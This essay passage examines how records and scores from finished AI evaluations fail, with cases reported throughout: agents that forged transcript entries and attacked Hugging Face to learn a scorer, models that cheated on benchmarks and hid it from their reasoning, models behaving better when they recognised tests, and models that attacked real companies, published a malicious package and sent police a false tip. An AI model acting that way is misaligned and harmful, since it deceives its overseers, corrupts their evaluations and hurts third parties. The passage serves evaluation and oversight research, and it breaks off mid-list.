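Reanalysis can look like a way for a builder to do bad work and have an engineer approve it afterwards. At Le Creusot, EDF cleared 79 of 80 irregularities in its own reactors within two months of the first announcement, although ASN then reviewed the most serious ones itself. Greenpeace (2017) complained that ASN had not made clear whether Areva had asked it to evaluate the forge's methods so that parts could get certificates of conformity retrospectively. At Hung Hom, MTR greatly reduced the planned strengthening after its engineers adopted new design assumptions, though it said these still met the building code.

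An engineer who knows which answer the client needs can often find another reasonable assumption to try. Suppose an unsafe beam has a 20% chance of passing under each of five defensible calculation methods. If the methods' errors are independent, the chance that the beam passes at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Methods usually share some errors, so the true figure would be lower, but a pass on the fifth attempt is still much weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first.

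Reanalysis also uses up margin, the spare strength that designers add partly because they can't foresee every mistake. When engineers use that margin to cover known mistakes, less remains for any still undiscovered.

Engineers assessing a finished structure may know things its designers had to assume. The three experts who thought Hung Hom safe used the measured strength of its concrete, which was well above what the design required, and the loads the structure would actually carry. The commission was satisfied that they had not lowered the safety factors. Ignoring such information could lead an owner to drill into a sound slab for no benefit.

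Lau answered that the building code represents the level of safety that people in Hong Kong expect, so a structure that falls short of it is not safe enough. The other three were probably right that the station would not have failed. But Lau had the better case that a contractor's mistakes should not entitle it to hand over a structure with less safety margin than the law requires.

Reanalysis is more credible if someone without a stake in the result sets the assumptions and the pass mark before anyone does the calculation. It must also be able to fail the work, as it did for parts of Hung Hom's walls and slabs. Even then, a contractor who pays nothing when its bad work passes has little reason to do better next time. The owner can separately charge the contractor for the investigation and the lost safety margin, even if nobody has to break any concrete.

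## How the records of finished AI evaluations have failed

Engineers who doubt a weld's records can sometimes inspect the weld itself, but anyone who doubts the result of a finished trial of an AI model has only the records to work from.

Mistakes in evaluation records can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A record that overstates a model's performance exaggerates the danger if the evaluation measures capability, such as how well the model can break into a computer, but hides danger if it measures conduct, such as whether the model keeps to its instructions. One faulty transcript can have both effects. If a model cheats on a hacking test and nobody notices, it may seem both better at hacking and more obedient than it is.

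### Altered transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, a model has to exploit a known weakness in some software to retrieve a hidden string, or flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through many steps with little supervision, and intended each one to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

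OpenAI let three researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents worked out within hours how to produce correct flags without hacking the software. Their instructions forbade getting flags this way, and the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject such flags. They therefore put much of their joint effort into making illegitimate flags look legitimate. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

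The investigators found clear signs of false entries, which show actions or results that did not happen, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. All these cases were brief, obvious trials of the technique. They found no run in which an agent had used it to stage a successful hack.

The 7% does not come from a random sample of the evaluation, because OpenAI had selected most of these transcripts for their agents' use of the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and no others altered anything, the share of all agents would be about 0.5%. But 96 is a minimum, because the automated search that produced it missed some false entries, including some by the agent that had started the message board. If the search found only half of the altered transcripts, the true share of the 1,300 would be about 15%.

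These entries were already false when the system stored them, so no earlier copy of the log holds the correct version. They resemble a reading that an inspector invented more than a true reading that someone later changed. The rest of the transcript still showed what the agents had done to prepare. The agents also often discussed the plan openly in their written reasoning, which they showed little interest in disguising. Some agents tried to remove or rewrite older entries as well. METR saw no sign that any had succeeded but could not rule it out.

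OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR, however, wrote that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts it was reading. OpenAI may mean only that no agent changed a log after the system had stored it. That would fit METR's findings, since METR also counts entries that were false when stored. The distinction matters little to someone relying on the transcript, because the entry is wrong either way.

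The agents had guarded against a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents' efforts did not raise their scores. But METR pointed out that an agent could have earned full marks by submitting a flag it had obtained by cheating. For anyone using the scores, that gap was a bigger threat than the false entries, because exploiting it required no forgery.

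A score inflated in this way would make a model look more dangerous as a hacker than it is. A convincing false transcript would do the same, and by hiding the rule-breaking it would also make the model's conduct look safer.

### What the investigators could not check

The investigators' own evidence was incomplete. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in their transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but that these transcripts included only a little over 90% of the activity, because most lacked small pieces and some ended early. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

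OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the systems that held it. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have materially changed the messages, partly because they had little reason to.

The investigators' method raises a more serious doubt. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Three people could not read them all in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. At Byron, supervisors at least made sure nobody re-checked their own inspections. A fresh copy of a model does not remember what another copy did, but it probably has the same tendencies.

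GPT-5.6 Sol left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and played down the deceptiveness of one agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project. METR worried that such summaries made the agents' conduct look better than it was. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them. These problems affect the counts and anecdotes more than the basic finding, because a person can confirm an obvious false entry by reading that part of the transcript.

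### Scores that count cheating as skill

A score can mislead even when the transcript is accurate, if the scorer gives credit for a shortcut. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for shortcuts in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI searched the transcripts with another AI model, which it had refined to reduce false alarms.

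The study covered 475 runs of each of five models, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
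| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between 14.1% and 7.8%, but it could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods have a large influence.

These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, so one cannot simply subtract them from a score. They are also minimums, because the search can miss cheating. AISI estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found, which reveals little about the kinds that people also overlook.

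When asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a much more reliable check. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

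AISI says that its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. How well this review protects the results depends on how much cheating the reviewers catch. If models cheated successfully in 40 of 475 runs, for example, reviewers who caught 90% of the cases would leave four false successes, adding less than one percentage point to the score. Reviewers who caught half would leave 20, adding about four points. AISI warned that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

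In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had used an AI tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating that had succeeded. People then confirmed each successful case. All the shares in the table are minimums.

| Test | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
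| SWE-bench Verified | Reading later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashing the target instead of using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These shares are small, but they are averages. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix real faults in software. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks by removing checks or writing code to suit the tests. That is 1% of o4-mini's runs, but the average across the five models is 0.2% because the tool found no such cases among the other four. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, so a single loophole could add almost seven percentage points to a model's score.

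Failed attempts were much more common. Models often guessed at flags on Cybench but were never right. Some edited the tests for their code, but this had no effect because the scorer restored the original tests before scoring. CAISI's low figures therefore don't contradict AISI's higher ones, which include failed attempts.

Low cheating rates in old transcripts also don't reliably predict the rates for newer models or other tests. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a finding that 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on another coding test, SWE-bench Pro, came from exploiting the project's stored history. The paper also notes that several developers publish hacking scores without correcting them for cheating. Anthropic excluded runs with cheating from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to its hacking scores. OpenAI and xAI did not adjust their hacking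 scores either. Outsiders therefore have only an unsupported record, as with the doubtful inspection forms at Byron.

Counting cheating as success makes a model look like a more dangerous hacker than it is. A developer who adds safeguards as a result errs on the side of caution. But an inflated score can also hide later progress. If a model solves 60% of tasks honestly and cheats to pass 35% more, and its successor solves 95% honestly, both score 95% even though real ability has risen by more than half.

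### Three estimates for one model

Once evaluators have found cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

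| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The estimate can move this far because it depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which puts tasks of that length beyond the model's horizon. It rises to 70% if cheating counts as success, which puts them well within the horizon, and is exactly 50% if the four are left out. METR also had few long tasks. The Decoder noted that only five of the 228 in its collection are meant to take 16 hours or more.

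Each way of handling runs in which a model cheated can mislead. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, which may make it look less capable, and so safer, than it is. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have, which may make it look more capable than it is. Leaving them out makes the capability estimate too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because the remaining tasks are easier.

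METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is like accepting a weld because of other tests after its inspection form has proved useless, except that some of METR's evidence came from OpenAI, the company under review.

### Tasks that nobody can solve as intended

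ExploitGym had faulty tasks as well as a weak scorer. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to hack through the intended weakness, according to METR. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever answered correctly.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Thirty per cent of 898 tasks is about 269, and if that many are impossible, models must have answered at least 70 of them correctly. Either the estimate is too high or models reached some correct answers in a way the task designers did not intend. OpenAI's scores alone are not enough to tell which, because its scorer did not check how models reached their answers.

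Impossible tasks lower an honest model's score. If 198 tasks are impossible and a model solves 525 of the other 700, it has solved 75% of the solvable tasks but scores only 58% overall. Anyone who takes the 58% as a measure of hacking skill will underestimate how dangerous the model is. If a second model solves the same 525 and passes 100 of the impossible ones by cheating, it scores about 70% and looks like the better hacker, although the two are equally skilled.

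Evaluators should produce a working solution to each task before using it, or at least report separately on tasks without one. Removing every unsolved task would be a mistake, because some may be possible but very hard, and evaluators particularly need to know when a model first solves one of those.

Impossible tasks can also change how models behave. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the ExploitGym message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. In another case, AISI misconfigured a hacking task so that nobody could solve it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

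Transcripts like these are poor evidence of whether a model can do the intended task, but useful evidence of what it does when stuck. The faulty tasks are not a good reason to ignore that behaviour, because ordinary users also give models tasks that turn out to be impossible. OpenAI called its own incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, which may be true of an attack on this scale.

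A better reason for caution about applying the results to OpenAI's products is that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it tested models with the instructions and software it uses for its coding product, and found that their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. To that extent, the ExploitGym transcripts overstate how dangerous the product is.

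### Accurate records of unusual behaviour

The AgentHarm error messages contained a clue that the model was in a test. When a model detects that it is being tested, even a correct score on a sound task can be a poor predictor of its behaviour after release.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to follow rules against "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models often speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the training made these remarks more explicit.

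The researchers then edited the model's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about a test and less common when they added some, as The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reported. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled which remarks the model saw. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledged that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have confounded the results.

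Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, of trials. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be 10%. The evaluation makes the model look much safer than it is, and checking the transcripts for false entries won't reveal the problem. The same is true if a model recognises a test of dangerous skills and deliberately does badly.

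Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. The ExploitGym agents recognised that they were in a test, and many kept breaking rules to satisfy its scorer. Some might not break rules in ordinary work, where there is no scorer. If so, their transcripts make them look more dangerous than they would be in use.

Evaluators can't easily measure how often a model recognises a test. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention fewer of those it recognises. AISI's finding that models often cheat without any sign of it in their reasoning makes the second explanation plausible.

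METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misconduct. But METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. On that view, clean transcripts are weak evidence of good conduct until evaluators have used known misconduct to show that their monitoring would detect it.

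## Re-reading, re-scoring or re-running a finished AI evaluation

An evaluator who doubts the result of a finished AI test can re-read the stored transcripts, re-score them, or re-run the test. Re-reading means looking again at what the model did and what went wrong. Re-scoring means deciding again which runs succeeded, usually with a corrected scorer, without running the model. Re-running means repeating the test on the same model with the fault corrected.

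Re-scoring requires reliable transcripts, because even a corrected scorer will score events that never happened if the transcript contains false entries. Re-reading also requires them, although a careful reader may notice a false entry. Re-running doesn't depend on the old transcripts, but it requires the same model, the same tools and an environment without the fault.

| What went wrong | Re-reading | Re-scoring | Re-running |
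|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript missing or cut short | Shows only what is left | Works only if the answer survives | Gives a new result |
| False entries | May expose them | Unreliable | Gives a new result, but doesn't recover the old one |
| Scorer rejected correct answers | Finds examples | Cures the fault | Unnecessary |
| Scorer credited cheating | Finds some of it | Removes the credit | Shows whether the model can succeed honestly |
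| Task was impossible | Often reveals it | Can only set the task aside | Works once someone has repaired the task |
| Model recognised the test | Helps only if the model mentioned it | No help | Helps only if the new test is harder to recognise |

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults that need different remedies in CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published research. One task asks for the colour of a line on a chart, and the scorer accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue". An evaluator can fix that by re-scoring the stored answers. In another task, the model was supposed to run three programs and read two labels off the final chart, but it found the labels in the code that draws the chart and never ran the programs. Re-scoring can remove the credit, but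 a re-run with the labels hidden is needed to show whether the model could have done the work.

### How a test differs from a weld

Repeating an AI test doesn't require damaging a structure to inspect it, but long tests can be expensive. Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. At $5 per million tokens, for example, one attempt would cost $500 to $5,000, and 500 attempts would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million. A university might not be able to afford that, but a company deciding whether to release a major model usually could.

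An exact copy of a model also stays the same as on the day of the test, whereas a weld may have corroded since its inspection. But that copy can be hard to get. Developers often test early versions and then continue training, so the model on sale may not be the one in the report. They also withdraw old models. An outsider with access only to the public version may unknowingly re-test a different model.

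Results vary even with an exact copy. If a model solves a task 60% of the time, a single re-run has a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of differing from the original result, even if nothing went wrong. Rare behaviour is harder to reproduce. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, there is about a 37% chance that none of 100 re-runs will show it.

Correcting the fault can also change what the test measures. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after the incidents described below, the company told outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements ("You do not have internet access"). The new wording is safer, but a model that behaves well under it may still have behaved badly under the old wording.

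### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It stopped all its hacking tests that same day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gained internet access.

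All three incidents happened in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. In four runs it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data.
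- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

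Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The break-ins might have stayed hidden if no one had re-read the transcripts. The scores would not have revealed them, because a score records only whether the model found the hidden text.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents, so a random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

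The July search was incomplete too. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, earlier than the first three.

In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so was misconfigured. It tried seven more times. It also broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated third party, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

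Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had them. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the search worked. A search that detects only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. But Anthropic already knew about these four, and they were much alike, since all came from hacking tests built by the same partner. Finding them is therefore little help in judging how well the search would find a different kind of misconduct. The first stage also discarded about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. Claude could review a random sample of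 those to check for missed cases.

### The October cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported more cases, in four groups: Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and said they had done minimal harm.

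In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic found it on 28 September, almost three weeks after publishing the results of its larger search. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on, but they called the delay unacceptable.

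This doesn't contradict the September finding, which concerned incidents at least as severe as the first four. But it does show that what reviewers find depends heavily on what they are looking for. A reviewer looking for break-ins may ignore a completed web form, especially if, as here, the instructions didn't forbid submitting one.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal, the company tested its new safeguards on the reported cases and they blocked every one. Blocking known cases is a useful minimum, but blocking cases nobody has found yet is a harder test. Anthropic is still scanning and expects to disclose more.

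### Why three in 141,006 is not a failure rate

The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs gives about one in 47,000, which is only half the share of runs affected. The six runs also aren't independent, because four were attempts at the same task with the same misleading company name.

The larger number is an even bigger problem because, although Claude could have reached the internet in all of these runs, it may have had little reason to in many of them. In three of the four known incidents, the model had lost its intended target or had failed to get what it needed from it. If only 600 runs had both internet access and a problem like that, six bad runs would be 1% of them.

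The second search shows how easily the ratio can change. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the July figure. The ratio fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many of them from tests and training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, and not because Claude had become safer.

The count of incidents is also a minimum, since it includes only those that the searches found and that were judged severe enough. To estimate how often a model behaves this way under particular conditions, an evaluator has to put the model in those conditions many times and count the results. Anthropic did something close to this in September and found far higher rates.

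### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct doesn't match what its developer intends. The models had been told they were offline, and their written reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

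By the end of August, the company was also blaming "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, objected that these terms imply intent and could mislead people. The warning is fair, because "motivated reasoning" can suggest that investigators know what went on inside the model. The September assessment used "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" instead. Investigators still worked mainly by reading the models' actions and written reasoning, but they also questioned the models and ran experiments to see what changed their behaviour.

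The experiments that best tested the July explanation used resampling, in which investigators take a stored transcript up to a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. This partial re-run needs the original model and a transcript that is reliable up to the chosen point, but nobody has to repeat the hours of work that came before.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation explained its attack. Investigators re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the July explanation had been complete, the second share should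 have fallen considerably as the first rose.

Mythos 5's belief about whether the machine was really online still had some effect on its behavior. When investigators added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. It apparently needed to be nearly certain that the connection was real before it would stop.

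Investigators also showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies answered yes 79% of the time. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% of the results as signs of the real internet. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies answered a direct question while the original model remarked on the results unprompted. But a failure to comment doesn't fully explain the gap, because the original model had described 72% of the same results as part of a simulation.

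In July, Anthropic treated the research model's decision to stop in a single run as a sign of progress, but resampling makes that decision look less reassuring. Investigators repeatedly restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5% of these continuations. If every group of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are closely linked, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

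Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but acted as though it had permission to attack. Stronger evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two-thirds of continuations. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages. A direct prohibition from the user cut it to zero. All three models had reached real systems through a configuration mistake, but they had gone wrong in different ways, which the July report had partly recognised.

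Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A transcript may accurately record a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is still the model's own account of its motives. Investigators would not normally accept an inspector's explanation for signing a false form without checking it.

Resampling also has weaknesses. Another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, and other models did most of the scoring. The continuations also start from transcripts that contain the model's earlier bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it. Investigators saw how strong this effect was when they reminded Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more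 turns since. Comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

Anthropic also used tools that try to translate the models' internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool produced a sign that the surroundings were real. These tools can make things up, so Anthropic rightly treated the result as only weak evidence.

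Anthropic kept its operational explanation in the September assessment. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But it changed its view of the models, which had behaved worse than a false belief could explain.

### The trouble with a safe re-run

Anthropic also built new tests that used a simulated internet to imitate the incidents. In the hacking version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the models and the task had no permitted solution, so these rates are not estimates of how often the models would do harm in ordinary use.

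In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had expressed a belief that the systems or people it was dealing with were fake. That belief was wrong in the original incidents but right in the re-run. A model that attacks a company it has correctly identified as fake may be harmless, or it may be making the same convenient assumption that led Mythos 5 to attack a real one, and it gets the same score either way.

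Re-running an evaluation is less useful for testing a model's conduct than its capability. An evaluator can seal the environment and run the test again to measure how well a model hacks, but can't responsibly reconnect the model to the internet to see whether it would attack real companies. The fault that made the original runs dangerous also made them informative, so their transcripts are worth keeping after the fault has been fixed.

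### How well machines review transcripts

People can't read 481 million transcripts, or even 9.2 million, so AI models do most of the re-reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the tool that CAISI used to find cheating in its old evaluations. The tool gives three AI models the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The list also includes a general category for any other cheating. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with its reasons, the relevant passages and its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. CAISI includes a case in its reported results if the average confidence is at least 5.

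Supplying the intended solution is sensible, because a reviewer who doesn't know how a task should be solved can easily mistake an unusual method for cheating. Requiring the relevant passages also lets a person check the claim quickly. Averaging the scores is more debatable. If one reviewer correctly spots a subtle trick and gives it a 9, while the other two give it a 2, the average is 4.3 and the case doesn't count.

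Mohl and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They built AI scanners for four faults: answers the model could find without doing the task, broken tools, easily guessed answers, and unclear instructions about answer format. They then compared the scanners' verdicts with those of human reviewers, using either different tests from those used to develop the scanners or new tasks from the same tests.

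The results varied widely. A scanner using GPT-5.4 caught about 93% of the transcripts with guessable answers, while one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the transcripts with broken tools. The low figure may be because failed commands are common and a reviewer has to know which ones the designers intended. In CORE-Bench, for instance, missing software packages are part of the challenge.

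The table applies their results for exposed answers to an imaginary set of 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which have the fault.

| When the two scanners raise an alarm | Faults found out of 100 | False alarms out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| If either one finds a clear fault | 75 | 180 |
| If their average rating, rounded down, indicates one | 39 | 36 |

The first rule is better for re-verification if people have time to check 255 alarms, because it misses 25 faults instead of 61. The second suits an evaluator who wants a quick list of likely examples. Neither would justify calling the other transcripts clean.

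When people check a larger share of the transcripts a scanner flagged than of those it didn't, they need to weight the results to estimate how many faults it missed. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts. People check 25 of the flagged ones and find 20 faulty, then check 25 of the 900 unflagged ones and find one faulty. Each flagged transcript they checked represents four, and each unflagged one represents 36. The estimate is therefore that the scanner caught 80 faults and missed 36, a catch rate of 69%. Without weighting, the rate would appear to be 20 of 21, or 95%. Mohl and colleagues used this kind of weighting to correct their figures.

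Their human verdicts weren't perfect either. The reviewers could see the scanners' output when they judged these transcripts, so they may sometimes have repeated its mistakes. At Byron, the second inspectors knew whose work they were checking, which raised a similar worry. The transcripts were also long and hard to follow, so the reviewers may have missed some of the same faults as the scanners.

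Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts an evaluator must check, without finding a fault, to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. They need about 75 if people read them and catch 80% of the faults, and about 120 if a scanner reads them and catches half. The calculation is the clean-sample formula from Byron, adjusted for an inspector who misses some faults. It covers only faults that leave a trace in the transcript, and an error in the scoring program may not leave one.

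A model's own reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated the attack as allowed on the basis of the model's repeated remarks about a simulation. When investigators gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. It would be sensible to review important transcripts both with and without the reasoning, since the reasoning sometimes contains a confession, as in the ExploitGym runs, and sometimes an excuse.

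Human confirmation helps, but people can also dismiss correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes done this with warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use too long.

A second review can introduce errors that weren't in the first. The July report said that the malicious package was available for roughly one hour. The first version of the September assessment said about 90 minutes, which Anthropic corrected the next day to less than an hour. Anthropic also corrected a statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems, when it had got into only one. Neither mistake affected the main conclusions. Repairing a scorer can also introduce new errors, so anyone who repairs one should run it on some transcripts that the old scorer judged correctly.

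### A worked case: 500 runs, 35 with doubtful logs

Suppose a developer has tested how well a model can hack by running it once on each of 500 tasks. The model passed 300, a score of 60%. Someone then discovers that the logs of 35 runs are doubtful. The scorer had passed 28 of those runs, which leaves 272 passes among the other 465.

The evaluators can start by calculating the model's lowest and highest possible scores, which requires no new evidence about the 35 tasks with doubtful logs. The model scored 272 out of 500 (54.4%) if it failed all 35, and 307 (61.4%) if it passed them all. If the developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 50%, the doubtful logs can't affect the decision, but they can if the threshold is 60%.

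Next, the evaluators re-read the 35 transcripts and sort them:

- Fifteen lack only some times and other minor details, and the test servers' own records confirm the rest. The scorer had passed 12 of these.
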